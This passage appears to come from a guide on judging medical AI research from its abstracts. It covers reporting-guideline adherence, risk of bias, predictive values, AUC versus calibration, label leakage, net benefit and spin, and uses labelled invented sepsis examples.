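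Trial reports look better at first. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 AI trials published after CONSORT-AI and found that the median report met 90% of the guideline's items. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) examined 19 trials and found that 65% of the items were adequately reported. Ko and colleagues covered 74 reports of generative AI trials published up to April 2026, almost all of them on LLMs, and give results for each item instead of an overall figure. The table shows the share of reports that met each of six AI-specific items.

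| Item | Martindale and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and type of model, in title or abstract | 89% | 84% | 86% |
| Intended use, in title or abstract | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Version of the AI | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Handling of poor or missing input data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |

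The columns are hard to compare because the teams scored differently. The 90% covers 51 items, 37 of which apply to any trial, while Zhong and colleagues counted only the 14 AI items. Martindale and colleagues also counted an item as met when it did not apply. Ko and colleagues were much stricter and gave credit only when a report answered every question under an item. For the version item, a report had to state which version was used, whether it was the same as in earlier studies and whether it changed during the trial, so some of the 77% that fell short may have named the version but missed one of the other points.

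Such ratings also depend on the rater. *AID-RT*, a paper on documenting AI in radiotherapy, cites an experiment in which six researchers scored ten articles with TRIPOD and PROBAST (a tool for judging bias) and agreed no better than chance. But Ko and colleagues' two reviewers, who worked from fixed questions, agreed well. The pattern down the columns is more trustworthy than any single percentage. In all three reviews, authors did very well on the title and abstract and much worse on several details needed to repeat the study.

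### Why the title and abstract items are the easy ones

Part of the explanation is that the two CONSORT-AI items for the title and abstract require very little. Authors want readers to know that their tool uses AI and what it is for, so they would report both without a guideline. The TRIPOD+AI and STARD lists require numbers and methods in the abstract, and authors meet these requirements far less often. For example, *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found no study that fully met the abstract requirements.

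The other details take more work, and sometimes the researchers don't have them. Half the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed used an off-the-shelf product such as ChatGPT. The company can change the model without changing the product's name, so "we used ChatGPT" doesn't identify what the patients received. Only 20 of the 74 reports gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer, and CONSORT-AI doesn't include it. A hospital that wanted to use the same chatbot often couldn't set it up the same way.

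Some of the items also fit LLMs badly. Liu and colleagues wrote the items on input data with scans and laboratory results in mind, and researchers can set a minimum quality for those in advance. In a chatbot trial, the input is whatever the participant types. This may explain why, of the 72 reports that should have described how researchers handled poor input, none did so fully. They could still have reported what happened when a participant typed something unusable.

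Journals rarely require reporting guidelines, either. Of the 52 journals in Martindale and colleagues' review, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. Only 10 of the 65 trials reported using it, and only nine (12%) of the 74 generative AI reports cited it. Those nine met 64% of the AI items, compared with 47% for the rest, but the guideline may not have caused the difference, since authors who cite one may be more careful anyway. Recommending a guideline without requiring it seems to do little. *European Radiology* advised authors to consult TRIPOD, yet *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* found that four of its 96 papers cited the guideline.

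### Why a complete abstract can describe a bad study

Complete reporting lets readers see a study's flaws but doesn't remove them. Suppose researchers build a sepsis model from the records of 800 intensive care patients at one hospital, 40 of whom had a sepsis code at discharge. They feed 150 variables into the model, and cross-validation gives an AUC of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.97). They could report all of this clearly, register the study and meet all 13 items of TRIPOD+AI for Abstracts. The study would still be poor, because 40 cases are too few to train a model with 150 variables and discharge codes can miss patients who had sepsis.

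Collins and colleagues state that the TRIPOD+AI checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, from the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, likewise tells readers not to use STARD to appraise a study's quality.

Risk-of-bias tools help a reader judge whether a flaw in the design or analysis has distorted the result. The main one for prediction models is *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the successor to a 2019 version. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Assessors also rate applicability, which is whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind. QUADAS-AI is a similar tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy.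 Risk-of-bias tools are easy to confuse with reporting guidelines because their names are so similar. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of AI checklists, classes PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline.

### Which of these questions an abstract can answer

An abstract is most useful for judging whether a model applies to patients like the clinician's own. If it includes the setting, the patients and the outcome, the clinician can usually decide this within a minute. An outside assessor can't decide it for them, because the answer depends on where they work.

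Questions about bias are harder. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used PROBAST+AI, describes what each area covers:

- For participants and data sources, assessors look at where the data came from and whether the patients were representative. A good abstract gives the source and the setting, but seldom how many patients the researchers excluded and why.
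- For predictors, they check whether each one would be available at the moment of use. An abstract can reveal an obvious problem, such as a discharge code in a model meant for admission, but usually names only a few predictors.
- For the outcome, they look at its definition, measurement and timing. The abstract usually names the outcome, and less often explains who decided which patients had it.
- For the analysis, they consider sample size, validation, missing data, overfitting (learning quirks of the training data) and data leakage, in which information from the training stage gets into the test. An abstract may give the number of events and the type of validation. Missing data and leakage nearly always require the full paper.

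*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that a study counts as having a low risk of bias only if every area assessed is low risk, while one high-risk area makes the whole study high risk. If the abstract reveals a high-risk area, a clinician can therefore reject the paper with some confidence. Otherwise, they have to read further before trusting it, because an abstract can't show that every area is low risk.

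An abstract can often reveal a study's most serious flaw. *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* applied QUADAS-AI to 34 studies and rated 94% at high risk of bias in the part that concerns the AI test itself, usually because the researchers had not tested it on external data. Sometimes even the full paper doesn't report enough to judge bias. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* decided against a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many papers left out so much that the ratings would mostly have measured poor reporting instead of bias.

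### Are word limits a fair excuse?

The evidence mostly suggests that all 13 items can fit in an abstract alongside the results, though authors can reasonably doubt this because many journals set a limit of 250 or 300 words. McGenity and colleagues note that the developers of STARD for Abstracts showed that all 11 of its items fit within 200 to 300 words.

In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) tested the point on a larger scale with 651 surgical trials. They had GPT-4o rewrite each abstract from the full paper within 250 words and score both versions for completeness. The average score rose from 9.1 to 16.5 out of 25, while the average length fell from 262 words to 219. GPT-4o's scores agreed only moderately to well with those of human experts, so the true gain may be smaller. Still, the rewritten abstracts were more complete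 despite being shorter, which suggests that lack of space is not the main problem. They remained well short of 25 points, which suggests that some omissions are unavoidable or that the facts were missing from the papers too.

Because of word limits, an abstract can't list 150 predictors, and it can reasonably leave the steps of model building and the finer rules for excluding patients to the full paper.

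An abstract has room for facts that take only a few words. Two sentences are enough to state whether the researchers developed or evaluated the model, where the patients came from, how many had the outcome, and what the reference standard was. A trial's abstract also has room for the comparison group and the primary outcome, which is the one result that the trial was designed and sized to measure. An abstract that opens with two sentences on the burden of sepsis, for example, could have used that space to report how many patients developed it. If any of these facts is missing, the reader can't classify the study and can reasonably skip the paper, unless the reader's hospital uses or may buy the tool.

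Confidence intervals and registration numbers also take only a few words, but so many abstracts omit them that their absence is a poor way to tell good papers from bad. Five in six of the later orthopaedic abstracts had no confidence interval, so a clinician who skipped them all would have little left to read. A missing interval matters less when the abstract gives the number of events, because the reader can then roughly judge the precision. A missing registration number matters little for a prediction model, since almost nobody gives one, but it matters more for a randomised trial. Registration is a standard item for trial abstracts, and the registry entry is the quickest way to check whether the reported outcome is the one the researchers planned to measure.

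## How should the performance figures in an abstract be read?

Clinicians can misread the figures in an abstract even after identifying the study design, but a little arithmetic prevents most of these mistakes. For example, a sensitivity of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are correct, and an AUC of 0.91 doesn't show how many alarms a ward would get.

### Positive predictive value depends on prevalence

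The table shows the results of a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients. Half the patients in one group have the condition, compared with 2% in the other.

| | 50% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Affected patients | 500 | 20 |
| Affected patients flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Unaffected patients | 500 | 980 |
| Unaffected patients flagged | 50 | 98 |
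| All patients flagged | 500 | 116 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | about 16% |

The test catches nine in ten affected patients and wrongly flags one in ten unaffected patients, whichever group it is used in. When the condition is rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the test correctly flags 18 patients and wrongly flags 98.

The general formula uses prevalence, which is the share of tested patients who have the condition:

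Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the 2% group, this gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or 0.155. Readers can do the same calculation with an abstract's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence among their own patients.

When a condition is rare, a small difference in specificity can greatly change the share of alarms that are correct. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested software for finding brain haemorrhage on 3,902 scans, 176 of which showed one. One product had a specificity of 97.2%, but only 108 of its 213 alarms (50.7%) were correct. Another had a specificity of 99.0%, and 159 of its 198 alarms (80.3%) were correct, partly because its sensitivity was also higher.

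Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. A high value is easy to achieve when the condition is rare. In the group where 2% of patients have the condition, the value is 99.8%, but a test that flagged no one would still reach 98%.

Studies enriched with sick patients, as reader studies often are, resemble the 50% group. Enrichment is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, but the positive predictive value then applies only to that sample. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* included far more high-grade precancer than a clinic would see, and warns that its predictive values would be lower at a prevalence of 5% to 10%. Reweighting the data can correct for this. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that enriched data, once reweighted to a realistic share of cancers, gave much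 the same results as a full screening cohort.

Correcting for prevalence isn't always enough, because sensitivity and specificity also depend on which patients are in the study. Some researchers compare patients who have obvious disease with healthy volunteers, and these groups are easy to tell apart. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the very sick patients inflate sensitivity and the very healthy ones inflate specificity. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a different pattern, in which sensitivity typically falls and specificity rises when a test moves from a high-risk population to a low-risk one. A likely reason for the rise is that unaffected patients in a specialist clinic often have similar conditions that cause false positives.

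*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 24,427 screening mammograms. About 0.8% of the women had cancer, whether or not they had earlier breast surgery or a metal biopsy clip. Among women with an "elevated" AI score, 13.6% of those with neither had cancer, compared with only about 5% of the others. Since prevalence was the same, the difference came mainly from false alarms, which were more than twice as common in women with earlier surgery or a clip.

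### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds, but a department has to choose one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women due for surgery, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. A reader could not calculate either number from the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC is high enough on its own to show that a model is useful. (*The Lancet Digital Health* published their guide in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.)

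An abstract may give sensitivity and positive predictive value at different thresholds. In their abstract, Ambinder and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92.1% for women without surgery or clips, counting both intermediate and elevated scores as positive. Their positive predictive value of 13.6% counts only elevated scores. The positive predictive value is 2.2% at the first threshold, and the sensitivity is 49.4% at the second. They label both reported figures correctly, but a hurried reader could easily assume that both apply at the same threshold.

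The AUC also depends on how much the patients' risks differ. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people and gave each a risk score that was exactly right, so that 25 of every 100 people with a score of 25% had the event. When most people's risks were near the middle of the range, the score had an AUC of only 0.67. When most people were at very high or very low risk, the AUC was 0.93. A modest AUC may therefore mean that the patients had similar risks, and a high one may mean that the study included both very sick and very healthy patients. Comparing AUCs from two abstracts is unreliable unless the models were tested on the same patients.

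### Good ranking with the wrong risks

The AUC doesn't measure calibration either, as with the sepsis model whose risks were all halved. Poor calibration can greatly affect treatment. For example, two models could sort the same 1,000 patients into three groups, with one of them tripling every risk.

| Patients | Share who have the outcome | Accurate model predicts | Tripled model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
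| 600 | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 300 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 90% |

Suppose one model predicts risk accurately and another triples the first model's predictions. Both rank patients in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.78. But the tripled model predicts a 30% risk for patients of whom 10% have the outcome. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they will treat 100 patients using the accurate model and 400 using the tripled one. Of the 300 extra patients, 270 would not have had the outcome even without treatment.

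A reader choosing by AUC would also have picked the worse of two real cardiovascular risk models described by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) in *Calibration*. In a study of two million UK patients, NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the traditional 20% threshold, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have been selected for treatment using NICE Framingham, compared with 110 using QRISK2-2011.

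Miscalibration is common when a model is used in a new setting, for example when it was developed at a university hospital and is applied at a regional one where the disease is less frequent. It is easier to fix than poor ranking. Researchers can often correct the predicted risks with a simple adjustment based on local data, but an adjustment that keeps patients in the same order can't raise the AUC. An external validation paper that reports a good AUC and poor calibration may therefore be worth saving, even though the model isn't ready for use as it stands.

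van Dalen goes further and argues that clinicians should judge risk scores by their calibration instead of their AUC. That goes too far, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be well calibrated and no help in deciding whom to treat. Readers need both figures. If an abstract gives the AUC alone, they can accept that the model ranks patients well but shouldn't trust its percentages.

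### Accuracy and F1 when the outcome is rare

Overall accuracy is the share of all patients whom a model classifies correctly. In the group with 2% prevalence, the invented test classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 90%. A model that labels everyone healthy would miss every case but still classify 980 correctly, an accuracy of 98%.

*Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) studied AI that looks for lung clots on scans done for other reasons. Of the 4,344 scans the AI analysed, 32 showed a clot, and the AI found 21 of them, a sensitivity of 65.6%. Its accuracy was 99.6%, but calling every scan clear would have been 99.3% accurate. The abstract sensibly gives the sensitivity and leaves out the accuracy.

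Many machine-learning papers report F1 instead, which combines sensitivity (called recall in these papers) with positive predictive value (called precision). F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The invented test has an F1 of 0.90 at 50% prevalence and 0.26 at 2%. The score also depends on which result counts as positive. If researchers counted "healthy" as positive in the 2% group, the same test with the same errors would have an F1 of 0.95.

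Experts disagree about F1. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedics, calls it particularly important when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria. They held that a measure should give the best expected score to a model that predicts the correct risks, and that it should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the harms of each kind of error.

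F1 improves on accuracy because a model that labels everyone healthy scores zero. But F1 doesn't count the patients a model correctly labels healthy, and it fixes the balance between missed cases and false alarms regardless of which is worse for patients. Separate figures for sensitivity and positive predictive value are more useful to clinicians. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which some abstracts give alongside the AUC, also changes with prevalence, so a low value for a rare disease doesn't necessarily mean a poor model.

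### Count the patients with the outcome

Only patients who have the condition count towards sensitivity, as with the 60 sepsis cases among 20,000 admissions. Ambinder and colleagues tested an AI on 2,493 mammograms from women with biopsy clips, but only 20 of these women had cancer. The AI flagged 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity was 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The tool could therefore miss almost a third of cancers or hardly any.

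A 95% interval comes from a method that should capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Different methods give slightly different intervals. The cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives 68% to 99%, while the researchers used the Wilson method and reported 69.9% to 97.2%. The number of cases matters far more. If the AI had flagged 180 of 200 cancers, the sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 85% to 94%. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

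The AI wrongly flagged 47.9% of the 2,473 women without cancer, and because there were so many of them, the confidence interval was narrow (45.9% to 49.8%). A large study of a rare disease can therefore give a precise rate of false alarms but a very imprecise rate of missed cases.

Image counts can be even more misleading. A study with 10,000 images may include only 50 patients, each supplying 200 images, and the AI is likely to make the same mistake on many images of the same tumour. In *What the Paper Doesn't Tell You*, a talk on reading AI research, Rudzicz (2026) warns that images from one patient may also end up in both the training and the test data.

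The number of patients a study needs depends on which performance measure it estimates. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the AUC, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. They prefer to calculate the sample size for each model, because precision also depends on how the predicted risks are spread. They also simulated 100 studies of a well-calibrated COVID-19 model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies because the samples were so small.

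In medical imaging, the number of cases needed varies even more widely. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on 24 tasks and found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases. The rule of thumb is still useful to a reader who has only the abstract, and it is safest to treat figures from fewer than 100 cases as rough.

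Claims that one model beats another need even larger samples. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that the typical gap between models was about 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and that the median test set for classification had 500 images. A test set would need at least eight times as many images to show convincingly that a gain of that size is real.

### How the reference standard can inflate a figure

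A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were in the study. If the reference standard is wrong, a very large sample will narrow the interval but won't correct the error.

Diagnosis codes are a common reference standard because they are already in the record. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, including kidney injury and low sodium. On average, the codes had a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98%. Coding habits also differed between hospitals. Kidney injury was coded in 0.3% of admissions at a children's hospital in Toronto and 4.6% of children's admissions at Stanford, although the rates of abnormal laboratory results were much closer, at 7.7% and 9.2%.

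Suppose 100 patients have kidney injury but only 20 have a code for it. A model flags 18 of those 20 and 30 of the other 80. Its sensitivity measured against the codes is 90%, but it found only 48 of the 100 patients. The codes also make the model look worse in one respect, because the 30 uncoded patients it correctly flagged count as false alarms.

When one reader supplies the correct answers, accuracy means agreement with that person, including any habitual mistakes. The problem is worse if the same person labelled the training data, since the model may have learned those mistakes. In *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, one pathologist annotated most of the material used to train and validate the AI and was also a reader in the study. A panel of independent readers, or a biopsy where one is possible, is a more convincing standard.

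The AI can also influence the reference standard. O'Herlihy and colleagues treated the routine radiology reports as correct, but radiologists wrote those reports with the AI's alerts switched on. A clot that the AI found was therefore likely to be reported, and if both the AI and the radiologist missed a clot, the scan counted as clear. The true sensitivity may therefore be lower than 65.6%. The method was reasonable for the study's main purpose of testing whether radiologists reported more clots after the AI was introduced.

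Performance figures are inflated most when the model's inputs already contain the answer, a problem called label leakage. If researchers define sepsis partly by an antibiotic order and also give the model antibiotic orders as a predictor, the model can score well because the input is part of the definition. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Staff finalise these codes after discharge, too late for a doctor on the ward to use. The models reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, and the most informative codes included brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published models that used a popular public database to predict an outcome of the same admission, 37 (40%) included such codes as inputs.

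A nearly perfect AUC for an outcome that doctors find hard to predict is a reason for suspicion. In *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation*, models of ovarian cancer risk had AUCs close to 1.0 when they used every available variable. The AUC fell to about 0.70 after the researchers removed suspect variables, though some of the drop may have come from having fewer variables.

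Sometimes the reference standard is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Rudzicz describes an algorithm that was meant to identify patients who needed extra care but predicted their future healthcare costs instead. Because costs also reflect access to care, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. A better target would have raised the share of Black patients among those flagged for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

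### Net benefit

None of the figures so far shows whether acting on a model does more good than harm. Net benefit does this by subtracting false alarms from correct ones, after giving each false alarm a weight that reflects how much harm it does:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ all patients) − (false positives ÷ all patients) × [threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)]

The threshold is the risk at which a clinician would act. A clinician who would operate at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct alarm.

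For the invented test at 2% prevalence, this gives 0.018 − 0.098 ÷ 9, or about 0.007. Treating nobody always scores 0, and treating all 1,000 patients would score −0.089, so using the test is the best of the three choices. If the treatment were riskier, clinicians might accept only four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, a threshold of 20%. The test's sensitivity and specificity would be the same, but its net benefit would fall to 0.018 − 0.098 ÷ 4, or about −0.007, so treating nobody would be better.

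ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women the more extensive operation. Both figures are high because almost half the women had a malignant tumour. The small difference still matters, because ADNEX would spare 296 women with benign tumours the larger operation, while missing 20 malignant ones. If each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the gain is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 the larger operation without missing any more cancers.

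Poor calibration can cancel a gain like this. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, an older Framingham model ranked patients about as well as the new models but overestimated their risk. Its net benefit was lower than theirs at every threshold and negative at the higher ones. After a simple recalibration, its net benefit came close to that of the best new model.

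An abstract should report net benefit when the researchers recommend a prediction model for a particular decision, such as whom to refer, treat or operate on. Van Calster and colleagues consider a measure of this kind essential for such models, along with the AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks. One sentence is enough if it gives the range of thresholds at which the model did better than both treating everyone and treating no one. A paper that only describes an early model doesn't need to report net benefit, and a randomised trial can measure benefit directly.

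Net benefit is still calculated from recorded outcomes, which can change once doctors act on the predictions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can harm patients even if its discrimination or calibration remains good after hospitals start using it. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will do badly whatever happens, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have helped. The prediction then looks correct because the untreated patients do badly.

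## Which wordings claim more than the study found?

Authors can report every number correctly and still claim too much in the surrounding text. Researchers call this spin. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for recognising spin in studies of prediction models, with or without AI. The framework covers both unconscious and deliberate spin, so a clinician who spots it need not conclude that anyone was dishonest.

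### Overstating the result and overstating where the model can be used

The framework has two categories. Misleading interpretation is a claim that a model performs better or worse than the study showed. Misleading transportability is an unsupported claim about where or on whom people can use the model, for example in routine care or on a different group of patients. The table lists the seven practices in these categories, with an invented example of each for a sepsis model.

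| Category | Practice | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Ignoring reasons why the performance may be too optimistic | "The model predicts sepsis with high accuracy", after training on 40 cases |
| Interpretation | Defending the methods with unjustified certainty | "Excluding incomplete records was the only sound approach" |
| Interpretation | Making emphatic statements about the model | "Our results clearly show" |
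| Interpretation | Using positive words that the results don't support | "Excellent", "superior", "novel" |
| Transportability | Recommending routine use without calling for external validation | "The model is ready for use on hospital wards" |
| Transportability | Dismissing an existing model because it did badly in one sample | "Current scores do not work, so we built a better one" |
| Transportability | Extending the model to an untested outcome, setting or population | "The model can also predict kidney failure" |

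Readers can easily miss that a paper unfairly dismisses an existing model, because the dismissal sounds like caution. An older model that overestimates risk at a new hospital may need only recalibration, but researchers publishing a new model have a reason to call the old one a failure.

The framework also lists 14 "facilitators" of spin, which are gaps that force readers to make assumptions, such as an AUC reported without a confidence interval or without a calibration result. Andaur Navarro and colleagues keep these separate from spin because a reader can't confirm that the wording doesn't match the findings.

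To confirm spin, a reader has to find a suspicious phrase and then check it against the study's design and results. A reader who has only the abstract can check claims about use more easily than claims about performance. If researchers built and tested a model on one hospital's records and conclude that it is ready for the wards, the reader can see the mismatch in the abstract. Whether a model's performance is "excellent" may depend on how the researchers handled missing data, which usually only the full paper explains.

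Strong wording isn't spin when the evidence supports it. If fewer patients died in the AI group of a large randomised trial, "reduced deaths" is accurate.

### How common spin is in AI papers

*Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to build or test prediction models. Twenty-one abstracts recommended the model for daily practice, but 20 of those studies had no external validation. Of the 71 abstracts that reported discrimination, 53 gave no estimate of its precision.

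In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) searched each section of 62 cancer studies from 2019 for words such as "novel" and "accurate", then judged whether the methods and results justified them. Thirty-five studies (56%) used at least one such word without justification. Unjustified words appeared in the abstracts of 17 studies but in the titles of only four. "Accurate" was the most common in abstracts, followed by "novel".

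Claims to beat earlier models were especially weak. Thirty-two of the 62 studies compared their model with a published one, and 19 claimed theirs was better. Only one study formally tested a published model alongside its own. The rest compared their figures with those in the original papers, which came from different patients. Twelve abstracts recommended clinical use as the next step, although no abstract reported net benefit or any similar measure.

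Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, presented a broader and more recent count at the Peer Review Congress in 2025. They covered 423 observational and interventional studies of medical AI published in 2023:

- 38 (9%) had leading words in the title
- 149 (35%) described the AI as superior to whatever they compared it with
- 236 (56%) focused selectively on significant results in the abstract's conclusion
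- 101 (24%) recommended clinical use without external validation in the same study

The last figure covers recommendations in the body of the paper, so it doesn't show how often abstracts contain them. The 2023 review found such recommendations in the main text of 74 out of 133 studies (56%). The two figures don't show that the practice has declined, because the earlier review covered only prediction models, while Yuan and Tan included all kinds of medical AI.

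Promotional language may also be more common in abstracts that use certain performance measures. Another research group trained a program to recognise promotional sentences and ran it on 1,200 randomly chosen health AI abstracts from PubMed. The rate of promotional language was 12% higher in abstracts that used the AUC (95% confidence interval 5% to 19%) and 16% higher in those that used F1 (4% to 30%). These differences are too small to help a reader judge a single abstract, and they don't show that the choice of measure caused the promotional language.

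Few abstracts openly advocate AI, at least in the better-ranked journals. In *Evaluative Stance Toward Artificial Intelligence in High-Quartile Medical Journal Abstracts, 2021-2025*, Wang and Poenaru (2026) used an LLM to classify the attitude to AI in 16,749 abstracts. The share that openly advocated AI fell from 2.9% in 2021 to 0.6% in early 2026, and 62.8% of all the abstracts were cautiously optimistic. Reviews were the most favourable type of article, at 73.1%, so a review may give clinicians a rosier verdict than the original studies did. The classification measures only attitude, however, and a favourable abstract may still be justified.

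Spin also occurs outside AI research. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 trials without a significant effect on the primary outcome and found spin in the conclusions of 45 abstracts (48%). *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that such papers attract more attention, which gives authors an incentive to use this language. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which an editorial intervention had no significant effect on spin in abstract conclusions.

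### One conclusion with spin and without it

Suppose researchers train a sepsis model on stored records from one hospital and set aside 1,680 admissions for testing, 42 of them with sepsis. The model has an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the hospital's existing warning score, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.10. At the chosen threshold, the model raises 200 alarms, 34 of them correct. The abstract concludes:

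> Our novel AI model accurately predicts sepsis and clearly outperforms existing warning scores. It can be readily integrated into hospital workflows, enabling earlier treatment and saving lives.

A version without spin could read:

> In stored records from one hospital, the model flagged 34 of 42 patients with sepsis, and 17% of its alarms were correct. Its AUC was slightly higher than the existing warning score's, but the difference could be due to chance. The model needs testing at other hospitals. We did not study its effect on treatment or survival.

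Each change corrects a particular claim:

- "Novel" has gone because it tells the reader nothing about whether the model works.
- "Accurately predicts" has become two figures. The model caught 81% of cases, but five in six alarms were false, and a ward would want to know both.
- "Clearly outperforms" has gone because the confidence interval includes no difference at all. The plural "scores" has become singular because the researchers tested only one.
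- "Can be readily integrated" has become a call for tests elsewhere. The study used stored records, so it could not show whether the model would run in a live system or how staff would respond.
- "Enabling earlier treatment and saving lives" has become a statement of what the researchers did not study. No patient was treated differently because of the model.

The first sentence of the original conclusion overstates the result, and a reader would need the figures to correct it. The second sentence's claims about workflow and lives are easier to reject, because the reader only needs to know that the study used stored records.

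### What spin does to clinicians who read it

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested the effect of spin in a randomised trial called SPIIN. They chose published abstracts with spin in the conclusion, all from cancer trials that had found no significant effect on the primary outcome, and rewrote them without the spin. One group of 150 clinicians assessed an abstract with spin and another 150 assessed one without. None of them knew the hypothesis.

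The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average answers, all on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous were the methods? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
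| Are you interested in reading the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.061 |

The first question was the trial's primary outcome, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.07 to 1.35. For interest in the full article, it was 0.08 to 1.47. The published abstract gives −1.13 to 0.05 for rigour, which doesn't fit a P value of 0.034. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign.

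The most important result for triage is that spin made clinicians keener to open papers on treatments that had shown no significant benefit, which can lead to wasted reading. The clinicians also rated the methods as less rigorous when the abstract had spin. Some may have sensed a problem, but on average they still rated the treatment as more beneficial.

The effect was modest, at less than one point out of ten, and even with spin the average rating for benefit stayed below four. A shift that small won't make a sceptic adopt a treatment, but it could change a clinician's decision about a paper they were unsure of. The participants were authors of trial reports, trial investigators and grant reviewers, who may be harder to mislead than clinicians with less research experience.

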